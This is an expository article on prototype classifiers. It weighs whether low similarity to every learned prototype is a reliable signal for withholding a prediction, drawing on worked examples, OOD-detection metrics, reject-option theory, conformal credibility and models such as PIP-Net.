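# Low similarity to every learned prototype as a sign that a prediction is unreliable

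## How prototype classifiers work, and why an unfamiliar input can get a confident answer

A prototype classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes by comparing each one with stored typical cases, called prototypes. A model for identifying birds might hold ten prototypes for each species and label a new photograph with the species whose prototypes it most resembles. Pattern-recognition researchers used the idea long before deep learning, with hand-designed features, and it has recently become popular again. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, found 486 studies that apply it to medical images, 401 of them published in 2024 or later.

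Part of the appeal of prototype classifiers is that they seem to have a built-in warning. When a new input resembles none of the prototypes, the classifier arguably has no basis for an answer. The low similarity could then serve as the cue to abstain, which means withholding the prediction or passing the input to a person or another system. Researchers disagree about whether low similarity is reliable enough to use this way. Classifiers already attach a probability to every answer, but a second cue is needed because of how they compute that probability.

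### From an input to a similarity score

The encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called the input's features. Each list marks a point in the feature space, which has one dimension for each number in the list. The prototypes are points in the same space. The classifier measures the distance from the input's point to each prototype and converts it into a similarity score, which rises as the distance shrinks. The disputed signal is the highest of these scores. If it is low, the input does not closely resemble any prototype.

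Comparing features works much better than comparing pixels. Two photographs of the same sparrow, taken from different sides, may have almost no matching pixels, yet a well-trained encoder gives them similar features. But the comparison can be only as good as the encoder. If representing a property never helped during training, the encoder may give the same features to two inputs that differ only in that property.

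The simplest prototype is the average of a class's features. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) used such averages to build a classifier that could learn a new class from a handful of labeled examples. The model encodes the examples and averages their features to get the prototype, so it can add a class without retraining.

A prototype can also be a learned vector, which training adjusts together with the encoder to improve classification. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning*, built such a model and added a training term that pulls each example's features towards the nearest prototype of its own class, so that the classes form tight clusters. The design allows several prototypes per class, but on a ten-class photograph benchmark, one per class gave 90.70% accuracy and two to five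 gave slightly less.

Other models tie their prototypes to patches of training images. The best-known is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That* and tested on 200 bird species with ten prototypes each. Its encoder produces features for a 7-by-7 grid of patches, and each prototype's score is its similarity to the closest of the 49. Training replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so a person can see what the model compares an input against. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head.

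The term "stored cases" fits some prototypes better than others. A ProtoPNet prototype is a piece of a training image. A class average summarizes several images and matches none of them exactly. A learned vector is a case only in a loose sense, since it need not match any example.

### Two prototypes and four inputs

Suppose an encoder produces two features and the model has two classes with one prototype each, A at (0, 0) and B at (2, 0). Let the similarity between an input and a prototype be exp(−d²/2), where d is the straight-line distance between them. The similarity is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the input moves away. The model divides each similarity by the sum of the two to get class probabilities. This is the same as applying the softmax, the standard last step in a neural classifier, to −d²/2.

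| Input | Best similarity | Probability of A | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0) | 0.88 | 0.95 | familiar, clear |
| (1, 0) | 0.61 | 0.5 | fairly familiar, ambiguous |
| (−6, 0) | 0.000000015 | above 0.999999 | unfamiliar, yet "clear" |
| (1, 5) | 0.000002 | 0.5 | unfamiliar and ambiguous |

The problem appears in the third row, where the input at (−6, 0) gets the most confident answer of the four even though it barely resembles either prototype. Its similarity to A is tiny, but its similarity to B is about a million times smaller, and the probability depends only on the ratio of the two.

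This does not depend on the points chosen, because the odds of A over B are exp(2 − 2x), where x is the input's first coordinate. Each unit step to the left multiplies the odds by about 7.4, however far the input already is from A. The second coordinate does not affect the odds, so an input at (−0.5, 5000) would get the same 0.95 as the near-perfect match in the first row.

Snell and colleagues showed that a prototype classifier using squared distances has the same form as the last layer of an ordinary neural classifier. If z is the input's features and c is a prototype, the squared distance between them is z·z − 2c·z + c·c. The term z·z is the same for every class, so it cancels when the softmax divides by the total, leaving only terms that are linear in z or constant. They used this to show how simple their model is, and it did no harm in their tests because every input belonged to one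 of the available classes. But when an input belongs to none of them, the classifier's probabilities are no better protected against false confidence than an ordinary classifier's. The model computes how far the input is from each prototype, but the softmax keeps only the differences between the squared distances.

ProtoPNet is a partial exception. Its similarity score is log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant, which approaches zero at large distances. Its last layer adds no constant, so an input far from every prototype gets class scores near zero and nearly equal probabilities. This is better than false certainty, but it looks the same as a tie between two good matches. At moderate distances, a weaker match can still get a high probability. If the two sparrow scores above went directly into the softmax, 3.954 against 1.447 would give a probability of 0.92, and so would 2.607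 against 0.1, even though the best match is much weaker in the second case.

The four inputs illustrate two conditions that people often fail to distinguish when they talk about "low confidence". An input is unfamiliar when its best similarity is low, whatever the probabilities. It is ambiguous when two or more classes match about equally well, whether that match is good or bad. A threshold on best similarity catches the third and fourth rows of the table, and a threshold on probability catches the second and fourth, so each misses an input that the other catches.

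Some published rejection rules blur the distinction between unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs. *Open-Set RF Fingerprinting via Improved Prototype Learning* (2023), which deals with recognizing radio transmitters by their signals, restates the threshold on the top probability as a threshold on the gap between the squared distances to the nearest and second-nearest prototypes. In the table's order, the gaps are 6, 0, 28 and 0, so this rule treats the unfamiliar input at (−6, 0) as the most clearly known of the four. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) multiplies the distance to each class center by one minus a softmax-style share that measures how much closer that center is than the others, and rejects the input when every product is high. The lowest products for the four inputs are about 0.06, 0.5, 0.72 and 2.55. Both unfamiliar inputs therefore score higher than the other two, but (−6, 0) does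 so only narrowly, because it is much closer to one center than to any other, and this offsets most of the effect of its distance. An operator also can't tell from a single combined score whether the input was unfamiliar or only ambiguous.

The 2018 study of learned prototypes offers an early test of how much the choice of rule matters in a real network. Its encoder produced just two features, as in the toy example. The researchers trained the network on handwritten digits and then mixed in photographs of animals and vehicles, which are about as easy to tell from digits as unfamiliar inputs get. With thresholds that accepted about 99.2% of the digits, distance to the nearest prototype rejected 99.99% of the photographs, while the same model's top probability rejected 96.31%. A conventional network of the same structure, thresholded on probability at nearly the same acceptance rate, rejected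 only 25.17%. The distance rule therefore helped, but most of the improvement over the conventional network came from training with prototypes.

### Uncertainty that data can cure, and uncertainty that it cannot

The difference between unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs resembles the older statistical distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data one collects. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table repeatedly with a ruler. The readings differ slightly, and taking more of them does not make the ruler less noisy. In classification, this kind of uncertainty arises when an input truly fits more than one label. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model can reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro's example is a model trained on one picture of a cat and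 a hundred of dogs. It works on dogs but fails on many cats, and the solution is to collect more cat pictures and retrain it.

Ambiguous inputs correspond only loosely to aleatoric uncertainty, and unfamiliar ones only loosely to epistemic uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro lists gaps in the training set among the causes of epistemic uncertainty and expects it to grow where training examples are sparse, which is roughly where similarity to the prototypes is low. But the input at (1, 0) may sit halfway between A and B either because it is a borderline case or because the encoder has not yet learned the property that would resolve the ambiguity. In the second case, more data would help even though the best similarity, 0.61, is fairly high. This does not settle whether low similarity is a measure of epistemic uncertainty in the formal sense.

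### What counts as out-of-distribution

Most experiments on unfamiliar inputs use the terms in-distribution, for an input from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD), for an input from a different source. The two sources can differ in two ways. In semantic shift, the input's true class is not among the classifier's options, so every available answer is wrong. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, as when the same classifier receives a cartoon of a cat. The correct answer is still available, and the model may well give it.

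The case for abstaining is therefore much stronger under semantic shift, which is why *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey that set much of the field's terminology, treats semantic shift as the main target of OOD detection. Under covariate shift, developers mostly want a classifier to keep working. The survey makes an exception for high-risk uses such as medical images, where it may be sensible to refuse any input that departs from the training data.

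OOD inputs also vary in how hard they are to detect. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training data, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from it. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a fox would be near-OOD and an airplane far-OOD. Genç et al. (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, describe how OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, groups its test sets by how close they are to the training data in meaning or appearance. This grouping is based on the images rather than their encoded positions, so an encoder could still place a fox far from the dogs or an airplane among them.

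Open-set recognition requires a classifier to label inputs from known classes correctly and to detect inputs from unknown ones. The survey treats this as the same task as OOD detection under semantic shift and says the two fields differ by custom. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split one dataset by class, train on some of the classes, and avoid extra training data from outside, while researchers in OOD detection use whole other datasets as the unfamiliar inputs. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) instead assigns semantic shift to open-set recognition and covariate shift to OOD detection, and points out that common tests mix the two. For example, if a model is trained on the object photographs of ImageNet and tested on photographs of places, the test images differ from the training data in both respects.

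Anomaly detection is less closely related. It treats the normal data as one group, without class labels. Li and colleagues note that an anomaly may also be a rare case from a sparsely populated region of the training distribution. A prototype classifier could easily give such a case a low similarity score, but rejecting it would count as a mistake on an OOD detection benchmark.

### Three ways to grade the signal

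The most common measure of a detector is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that it scores a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three in-distribution inputs have similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to their closest prototypes, and two OOD inputs have 0.5 and 0.1. The OOD input has the lower similarity in five of the six possible pairs, the exception being 0.5 and 0.4, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but somewhat removed from practical use, where someone has to choose one.

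FPR95 is the fraction of OOD inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. If 10 of 40 OOD inputs pass, the FPR95 is 0.25. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where "positive" means accepted as familiar, so lower is better.

Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, compared rules on the same features from the same encoder to isolate the effect of the rule. The task was to identify which application had produced encrypted network traffic, with three applications held out of training as the unknowns. Averaged over 15 runs, similarity to the nearest prototype reached an AUROC of 0.929 and an FPR95 of 0.359, compared with 0.855 and 0.559 for the top softmax probability. The AUROC difference is within the variation between runs, so the FPR95 difference is the better evidence. The test set held 25,350 known flows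 (a flow is one exchange of packets between two machines) and 7,509 unknown ones. On that mix, roughly one accepted flow in ten would come from an unknown application under the prototype rule, compared with one in seven under the probability rule. The prototype rule would therefore still let through many confident answers about applications that were absent from training.

The energy score, another rule in their comparison, adds up the exponentiated class scores before the softmax divides by their total. Its FPR95 was 0.361, practically the same as for prototypes. This fits the algebra above, because much of what the probability rule lacks is the overall level of the scores, which the division removes. When Sharma and colleagues took out the training terms meant to gather each class and push the classes apart, rejection by prototype unexpectedly improved, from an AUROC of 0.919 to 0.949.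 They suggest that spreading out the known classes fills more of the feature space, so an unknown input is more likely to land near some prototype. This explanation is still a conjecture, since it rests on five variants of one model and a correlation of borderline significance. It is also hard to reconcile with the digit experiment, where training with prototypes helped a great deal.

The risk-coverage curve accounts for ordinary mistakes on familiar inputs, which AUROC and FPR95 do not measure. It plots the error rate among answered inputs against the share of inputs answered. Suppose a model gets three of ten inputs wrong: the two with the lowest best similarity and the one with the second highest. If it answers all ten, the error rate is 30%. If it withholds the bottom two, it makes one error in eight answers, or 12.5%. If it withholds the bottom five, the rate rises to 20%, because the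 high-similarity error remains among only five answers. A signal can separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs very well and still produce a disappointing curve if most errors fall on familiar inputs.

### The argument for abstaining, step by step

With these terms in place, the case for treating low similarity as a reason to abstain fits into four lines.

1. The model's grounds for an answer are the stored cases that the input resembles.
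2. This input resembles none of them.
3. So the model has no grounds for its answer.
4. So it should abstain.

Step 3 follows from the first two. Step 4 also assumes that a model should not answer without grounds. How plausible that is depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and on who or what takes over when the model gives no answer.

Not every model called a prototype classifier bases its predictions entirely on similarity to prototypes. Le and colleagues describe some designs in which a second pathway bypasses the prototypes and also contributes to the prediction, and others that use prototypes in training and then discard them. Even when a prediction depends only on similarity to prototypes, the image patch shown to the user may not fully account for the match, because a deep network's features for a patch also depend on pixels outside it. Of the 101 papers that Le and colleagues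 examined closely, 26 offered explanations in terms of image parts or example cases, and only four tested whether those explanations were faithful to what the model computes.

Advocates of withholding an answer when no prototype matches accept all four steps, but three other groups dispute premise 2. The first argues that the measurement should account for each class's spread, as Mahalanobis distance does, because a distance that is normal in a class whose members vary widely would be suspicious in a compact one. The second argues that the encoder may map an unfamiliar input to the same features as a familiar one, so the input scores as similar to a stored prototype even though it resembles none of them. This group wants to train encoders that keep such inputs apart. The third, which includes Li and colleagues, makes the most radical objection. They argue that no distance in a classifier's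 feature space can establish premise 2, because training on the known classes doesn't require the features to capture what would distinguish an unfamiliar input.

Proponents of the remaining view dispute step 4, not the premises. They care about wrong answers, and an unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to one. The classifier may label the cartoon cat correctly even though no stored prototype is a close match. The input at (1, 0) easily passes a similarity check, but the classifier's answer for it is no better than a coin toss.

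## The case for withholding an answer when no prototype matches

Some prototype is always the nearest, even when the input resembles none of them. The argument for abstaining is that the nearest prototype is then not a useful basis for a prediction.

The argument is strongest for models that classify only by comparison. If someone explains a classifier's answers by their similarity to its prototypes, that explanation fails when an input resembles none of them. A defender of an ordinary neural network could reply that its answers never depended on resemblance to particular cases, so a lack of resemblance is no reason to doubt them.

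Advocates of withholding an answer when no prototype matches can argue that its reliability is unknown, without having to show that it would be wrong. Suppose a bird classifier got 90% of its test photographs right, and most of those photographs lay close to some prototype. The 90% describes how well the model does on photographs like those, so an operator who relies on it for a photograph far from every prototype has no estimate of how likely the answer is to be right.

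The check also needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, because it measures only the distance to known cases. In *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, a survey of rejection rules, Dalitz (2009) explains why a developer can't simply add an "unknown" class. Nobody knows how its members are distributed, so no training set can represent them.

### Two reasons to refuse

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derives the best rule for when a classifier should refuse to answer, assuming it knows the true probability of every class. The classifier rejects an input when the highest probability falls below a threshold, and no other rule with the same error rate rejects fewer inputs.

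The threshold for withholding an answer depends on the losses assigned to errors and rejections. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 10, a rejection has a loss of 1 and a correct answer has no loss. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected loss of 10(1 − p), which is more than 1 whenever p is below 0.9, so the classifier should reject inputs below that threshold. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derived a limit on how often this rule rejects inputs when there are two classes. Each rejected input would have had at least a 10% chance of producing an error, so the rejection rate can be at most ten times the error rate of the same classifier without rejection. If that error rate is 2%, the rule rejects at most 20% of inputs.

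This assumes that the list of classes is complete and the probabilities are correct, so the only reason to refuse is that the classes are hard to tell apart. The unfamiliar input at (−6, 0) in the earlier example has a top probability above 0.999999, so Chow's rule accepts it at any threshold a developer is likely to choose.

*The Nearest Neighbor Classification Rule with a Reject Option* (Hellman, 1970) dropped the assumption that the probabilities are known. Its rule takes the k labeled examples nearest to the input and answers only if at least k′ of them share a class. With k = 5 and k′ = 4, it answers "sparrow" if the neighbors are four sparrows and one finch, but rejects the input if they are three sparrows and two finches. However, the rule ignores how far away the neighbors are. If examples of A and B cluster around their prototypes, the five nearest neighbors of the input at (−6,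 0) all belong to A, so the rule answers A.

Ignoring distance made sense in the theory of the time. Dalitz recalls Cover and Hart's proof that the distance from an input to its nearest neighbor shrinks to zero as the training set grows without limit. With unlimited data from the same source as the inputs, every input would have a close match. But training sets are finite and inputs sometimes come from a different source, so an input can be far from every training example.

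In 1993, Dubuisson and Masson named Chow's kind of refusal ambiguity rejection and added distance rejection, for an input so far from the training examples that it probably belongs to none of the known classes. The simplest test, which Dalitz traces to them, compares the mean distance from the input to its k nearest neighbors with a threshold. The distinction is still used, though distance rejection is now often called novelty rejection, as in the survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), and in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025).

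Dalitz tried distance rejection on two books of Byzantine chant, printed in 1825 and 1847. The training set held 5,462 clean symbols. The test pages held 11,549 shapes, including 843 broken, touching or unknown symbols and 2,771 pieces of noise. Mean distance identified the distorted symbols well, even with the threshold set to reject few sound ones. It did much worse on the noise, because specks of dirt often look like the dots and commas in the notation. Such a speck has a close but misleading match among the stored cases, so the argument for abstaining when nothing matches doesn't apply to it.

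Classifiers with learned prototypes can use similar rules. In *Rejection Strategies for Learning Vector Quantization*, Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2014) added reject options, some of them geometric, to an older family of models whose prototypes are learned vectors. The options raised accuracy in most cases and performed comparably to the theoretically optimal rule where they could calculate it. This is good evidence that withholding an answer helps, but it concerns mistakes among known classes more than inputs from unknown ones.

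### What a credibility of 1% means

A raw distance has no natural scale, so a value of 7 may be ordinary in one feature space and extreme in another. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, deals with this by ranking the new input against a calibration set of familiar examples held out from training. The developer picks a nonconformity measure, a number that rises as an input fits a label less well, and computes it for each calibration example and for the new input. The new input's credibility is the share of calibration examples that fit no better than it does.

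Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, applied this to ordinary neural networks. A network processes an input in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers. Most prototype classifiers compare inputs only at the end of this process. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors compares them at every layer, without retraining the network:

1. Run all the training examples through the trained network and store every layer's output.
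2. Run the new input through the network and, at each layer, find the k training examples with the most similar outputs. Papernot and McDaniel used k = 75.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbors, over all layers, that carry a different label. This count is the label's nonconformity.
4. Do the same for each calibration example, using its true label.
5. Give each possible label a p-value, the share of calibration examples whose nonconformity is at least as high.
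6. Predict the label with the highest p-value. That p-value is the credibility of the prediction.

Suppose a digit classifier finds 300 neighbors for a new image across its four layers. Of these, 180 are 3s, 90 are 5s and the rest are scattered among other digits. The nonconformity of a label is the number of neighbors with a different label, so it is 120 for the label 3 and 210 for the label 5. If 12 of 1,000 calibration examples had a nonconformity of 120 or more, the label 3 has a p-value of 0.012. If none reached 210, the label 5 has a p-value of zero. The model therefore predicts 3 with a credibility of 0.012.

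Papernot and McDaniel report a second number, confidence, which is one minus the second-highest p-value and is 100% here. The two numbers are compatible because the label 3 fits far better than any other label but is still a very poor fit.

Many versions of conformal prediction count the new image as one of the calibration examples, which gives 13/1,001, or about 0.013. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in a ranking from worst fit to best. Ignoring ties, its chance of being among the worst 13 is therefore 13/1,001.

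This guarantees that a rule that abstains whenever credibility is 5% or lower will refuse at most about 5% of familiar inputs, with any encoder and any nonconformity measure. The guarantee covers only false alarms. Even a random number is a valid nonconformity measure, but a rule based on it would refuse only about 5% of unfamiliar inputs. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular measure makes credibility useful.

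Papernot and McDaniel trained one network on handwritten digits and another on photographs of house numbers, then gave each two kinds of unfamiliar input.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean credibility | Mean softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Letters A to J in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | Photographs of animals and objects | 15% | 52% |
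| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

The last two columns are on different scales, so a lower average on unfamiliar inputs doesn't by itself mean a better separation from familiar ones. Papernot and McDaniel found that softmax confidence on familiar images was nearly always above 80%, while credibility on familiar house numbers was spread over the whole range.

The credibility column can, however, be converted into approximate AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Mean credibility is the chance that a random calibration example fits no better than a random unfamiliar input, and AUROC is roughly one minus that chance. The four rows therefore imply AUROCs of about 0.94, 0.91, 0.85 and 0.82, or somewhat higher, because ties raise credibility and because calibration examples are scored on their true label even when another label fits better. The softmax averages can't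 be converted this way because they aren't ranks. So credibility separates these inputs from familiar ones fairly well, but the table doesn't show how much it improves on the softmax.

The other half of the experiment, which uses rotated images, tests covariate shift, because a tilted 4 is still a 4. Papernot and McDaniel count low credibility on these images as a success because networks classify rotated images poorly unless they have trained on some.

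Two other results suggest that credibility reflects how well the training data support a prediction. Predicting from neighbors was about as accurate as using the original network, at 99.1% against 99.2% on handwritten digits and 90.9% against 90.6% on house numbers. The researchers also looked for test images where the method gave high credibility to a label that contradicted the official one, and found images whose official label was plainly wrong or at least debatable.

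### Counting neighbors or measuring distance

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors uses distance only to choose the neighbors, and its nonconformity score depends on how many of them have a different label from the candidate label. Even an input far from all the training data gets zero nonconformity and 100% credibility if all 300 neighbors carry the same label. In Dubuisson and Masson's terms, the method is an ambiguity check, similar to Hellman's vote but repeated at every layer.

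Repeating the check at every layer probably explains much of the method's success on unfamiliar inputs. A letter scores as credible only if its neighbors at every layer are examples of a single digit. The early layers respond to edges and simple shapes and have not yet separated the digits into classes, so a letter's neighbors there are likely to be a mixture of digits. This is true whether the letter is near the digits or far from them in the final feature space.

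*ProtoAttend* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) also measures agreement. The model classifies an input from a weighted mixture of up to 32,768 training examples, with weights that add up to one. Its confidence score is the total weight on examples that carry the predicted label. Arık and Pfister trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested whether the score could separate those images from the house numbers in SVHN. The AUROC was 0.838, meaning that the house number got the higher score in about one in six pairs of images, one from each dataset. They described this result as level with the best methods of the time. Because the weights always add up to one, the score can fall only when the stored examples disagree, so an input unlike any of them still gets full confidence if all its weight is on examples of one class. The score was more clearly useful for catching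 ordinary mistakes. On handwritten digits, refusing 0.45% of the inputs reduced the error rate to 0.21%.

In *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, Card, Zhang and Smith (2019) based credibility on distance. Their model treats every training example as a prototype and weights it by exp(−d²), where d is its distance from the input in feature space. The probability of a class is the total weight of its examples divided by the total weight of all examples. This division has the drawback described earlier, and Card and colleagues found that their model, like ordinary networks, often produced high probabilities on unfamiliar inputs.

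Credibility is calculated without the division, so the nonconformity of a class is minus the total weight of its examples. With a single example at each of the prototypes A and B, the input at (−0.5, 0) gets a weight of 0.78 from A, and the one at (−6, 0) gets about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Almost every calibration example would have more support than the second input, so its credibility would be close to zero. A measure based on probability would give the same input a credibility near 100%, because it lies so far on A's side of the boundary.

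The difference matters most in an experiment on forest maps, where the task was to identify one of seven types of tree cover from measurements such as elevation and slope. Card and colleagues left one type, the stunted mountain trees called krummholz, out of training and then tested the models on it. An ordinary network with probability-based nonconformity gave these inputs a mean credibility of 0.9, which means that on average they fitted as well as or better than 90% of the familiar calibration examples. A different model with the distance-based measure gave them a mean of 0.2. The two models behaved almost identically on familiar images when they used the same measure, which suggests that the measure made most of the difference.

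The gain was smaller when the models had trained on pictures of clothing and received handwritten digits. Both methods gave the great majority of the digits low credibility, and the distance-based scores were only somewhat closer to zero. This may be because krummholz lay beyond a known class, like the input at (−6, 0), while many of the digits fell between classes, where probability can also be used to detect an unreliable prediction.

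With the distance-based measure, accuracy was practically the same as an ordinary network's on eight of nine datasets and 1.4 percentage points lower on the forest data. The measure was also slightly worse at narrowing the answer down to one label on familiar clothing images.

Abstaining can also discard correct predictions. Card and colleagues describe a picture of wide-legged trousers that a model classified correctly. Most trousers in the training set had narrow legs, so even the closest examples received low weights. They present the low weights as a reason to be skeptical of the prediction, and they are right if we accept the argument for abstaining. But a rule that refused every weakly supported answer would have rejected this one.

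### PIP-Net and the score of zero

Credibility adds a statistical check to a model that would otherwise always make a prediction. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) tried in *PIP-Net* to build the refusal into the classifier itself, so that an image without recognizable parts scores near zero for every class. They describe such an output as equivalent to "I haven't seen this before".

PIP-Net works on patches, as ProtoPNet does, but its prototypes are the encoder's output channels instead of stored points to which it measures distances. People find out what each prototype stands for by looking at the training patches that activate it most. One might respond to pointed ears and another to a striped coat.

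The encoder divides the image into a grid of patches, 26 by 26 in one version, and produces one number per prototype for each patch. A softmax across the prototypes turns these numbers into shares that add up to one. A patch might have a share of 0.97 for the "pointed ear" prototype, with the remaining 0.03 spread over the others.

Second, the model takes each prototype's highest share anywhere in the image as its presence score. A presence score of 0.97 for "pointed ear" means at least one patch strongly matched that prototype. Several prototypes can be present at once, because different patches can match different ones.

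Third, the model scores each class by multiplying the presence score of each of its prototypes by a learned weight and adding the results. If a cat breed has a weight of 10 for pointed ears and 6 for a striped coat, an image with presence scores of 0.9 and 0.8 gets 9 + 4.8 = 13.8 for that breed. An image with presence scores of 0.02 and 0.01 gets 0.26.

PIP-Net's weights can't be negative, and the model adds no constant. A class's score can therefore come only from parts that are present, never from the absence of another class's parts. If none of the relevant prototypes is present, every class scores zero. At test time PIP-Net reports the scores without a final softmax, so zero scores stay zero.

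Training is harder because the standard method needs class probabilities, which normally come from a softmax. Nauta and colleagues point out that the usual ways of rescaling the scores before the softmax would spoil the design. Batch normalization, for instance, shifts scores of zero to some other value. The researchers instead pass each class score through log((pω)² + 1), where pω is the sum of the presence scores p weighted by ω. A sum of zero stays zero, because log(1) is zero.

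The function also helps make the weights sparse. The softmax exponentiates its inputs, which undoes the logarithm, so the training probability of a class with score s is s² + 1 divided by the sum of that quantity over all classes. Nauta and colleagues give the example of scores 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1. A plain softmax gives the second class a probability of 0.983, which creates little pressure to shrink the other classes' weights. With their function the probability is 43.25/51.1, or about 0.85, so the pressure continues. In the finished models, more than 99% of the weights are zero.

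The same formula shows why familiar images end up well above zero. In a model with 37 classes, an image that scores s for its true class and zero for the rest has a training probability of (s² + 1)/(s² + 37) for its true class. This is about 0.05 at s = 1 and reaches 0.9 only when s is about 18. Training therefore pushes the true class's score high enough to leave room for a threshold between it and zero.

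Nauta and colleagues trained a separate PIP-Net on each of three datasets, which cover 37 cat and dog breeds, 200 bird species and 196 car models, and tested each model on the other two datasets. The table gives the FPR95 for each pairing, with a separate threshold for each class.

| Training data | Pets accepted | Birds accepted | Cars accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | – | 12.9% | 0.9% |
| Birds | 8.1% | – | 1.1% |
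| Cars | 5.6% | 7.8% | – |

These are good results for a model that never saw an unfamiliar image in training. They are best when the unfamiliar images have little in common with the training images. The pet model accepts nine in a thousand car images but 129 in a thousand bird images, because birds share eyes and some sort of patterned coat with cats and dogs. All six tests take their unfamiliar images from a different dataset. A bird species outside the 200 in the training set would be much harder for the bird model, because its beak and wings would match prototypes that carry weight for known species, and its scores would be well above zero. The table also doesn't compare this rule with another on the same network, such as the top softmax probability, so it can't show how much of the performance comes from the scoring design.

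### When every patch has to match something

The softmax in PIP-Net's first step makes it hard to claim that nothing matched. It forces each patch's shares to add up to one, so every patch belongs to some prototype, even a patch of a car's bumper in a model trained only on pets. The shares also depend only on the differences between the encoder's outputs. If three prototypes get outputs of 5, 1 and 1 for a patch, the shares are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Outputs of −5, −9 and −9 give exactly the same shares, although every output is much lower. The same problem arose for classes with the input at (−6, 0).

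Before PIP-Net learns any classes, it is trained on pairs of altered copies of the same image to assign matching patches to the same prototype. The training objective is best satisfied when each patch belongs entirely to one prototype, which makes the assignments decisive. The objective does not train the encoder to spread an unfamiliar patch evenly over all prototypes, which would be the natural way to indicate that none fits.

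PIP-Net can still produce scores near zero because most of its prototypes don't count toward any class. One version has 768 prototypes, but the pet model uses only 172 of them on average. The other 596 or so have no weight for any breed, so a patch assigned to one of them adds nothing to the scores. A car gets a low score when its patches are assigned to these unused prototypes.

A zero from PIP-Net therefore means that no patch resembled a useful prototype more than it resembled the unused ones. The argument for abstaining requires a stronger condition, that the input resembles no stored case at all. PIP-Net may assign a headlight to the prototype for a cat's eye because the other 767 prototypes fit even worse, and one such patch is enough to register an eye because the presence score keeps only the best of 676 patches. It may also assign a slightly unusual ear to an unused prototype that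 happens to fit better, and so lose evidence it should have had.

How often either happens has to be measured. The low acceptance rates for cars suggest that unused prototypes absorb most patches of that kind. But having more unused prototypes doesn't guarantee better rejection. The pet model has the most of the three models, and it also has the worst single result, on birds. The models' training data also differ, so this comparison can't isolate the cause. A more direct test would check whether the encoder's outputs before the softmax are lower for patches of unfamiliar objects. If they are, PIP-Net discards a usable measure of absolute similarity in its first step, much as an ordinary prototype classifier does in its last step.

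## The case for giving prototypes a spread and measuring distance by it

A distance from a prototype is hard to interpret without knowing how far genuine members of the class usually lie from it. A new photograph 7 units from a species' prototype is ordinary if most photographs of that species lie 6 to 8 units away, but an outlier if nearly all lie within 2 units. Credibility solves only part of this problem, because with a plain distance as the nonconformity measure it applies one scale to every class and direction in the feature space. Advocates of measuring by spread want the distance itself to reflect how much class members vary.

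They keep the encoder fixed and change only the prototypes and the distance measure. This is practical because the best encoders usually come already trained, sometimes on data that isn't public, and few users could retrain them.

### From straight-line distance to Mahalanobis distance

Most of the examples so far have used Euclidean distance, the length of a straight line between two points. The main alternative in prototype classifiers is cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two points from the origin. It is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are at right angles. For a prototype at (3, 0), the inputs (1, 0) and (3, 2) are both 2 units away, but the first has a cosine similarity of 1 and the second 0.83. Cosine similarity makes sense if the length of a feature vector carries no useful information. If the model first rescales all vectors to length 1, both measures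 rank inputs in the same order, because the squared distance is then 2 minus twice the cosine similarity.

Neither measure accounts for spread. Suppose a class has a standard deviation of 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another. A point 3 units from the class average is one standard deviation away if it lies in the first direction and six if it lies in the second. Mahalanobis distance counts in these units, so it gives 1 and 6 where Euclidean distance gives 3 for both. If a point differs from the average in both directions, the squares add up: 3 units in the first and 1 in the second give 1² + 2² = 5, a distance of about 2.2. In general the squared distance is

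(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where z is the input's features, μ is the class average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Detection scores normally use the squared value, so the two points above would score 1 and 36.

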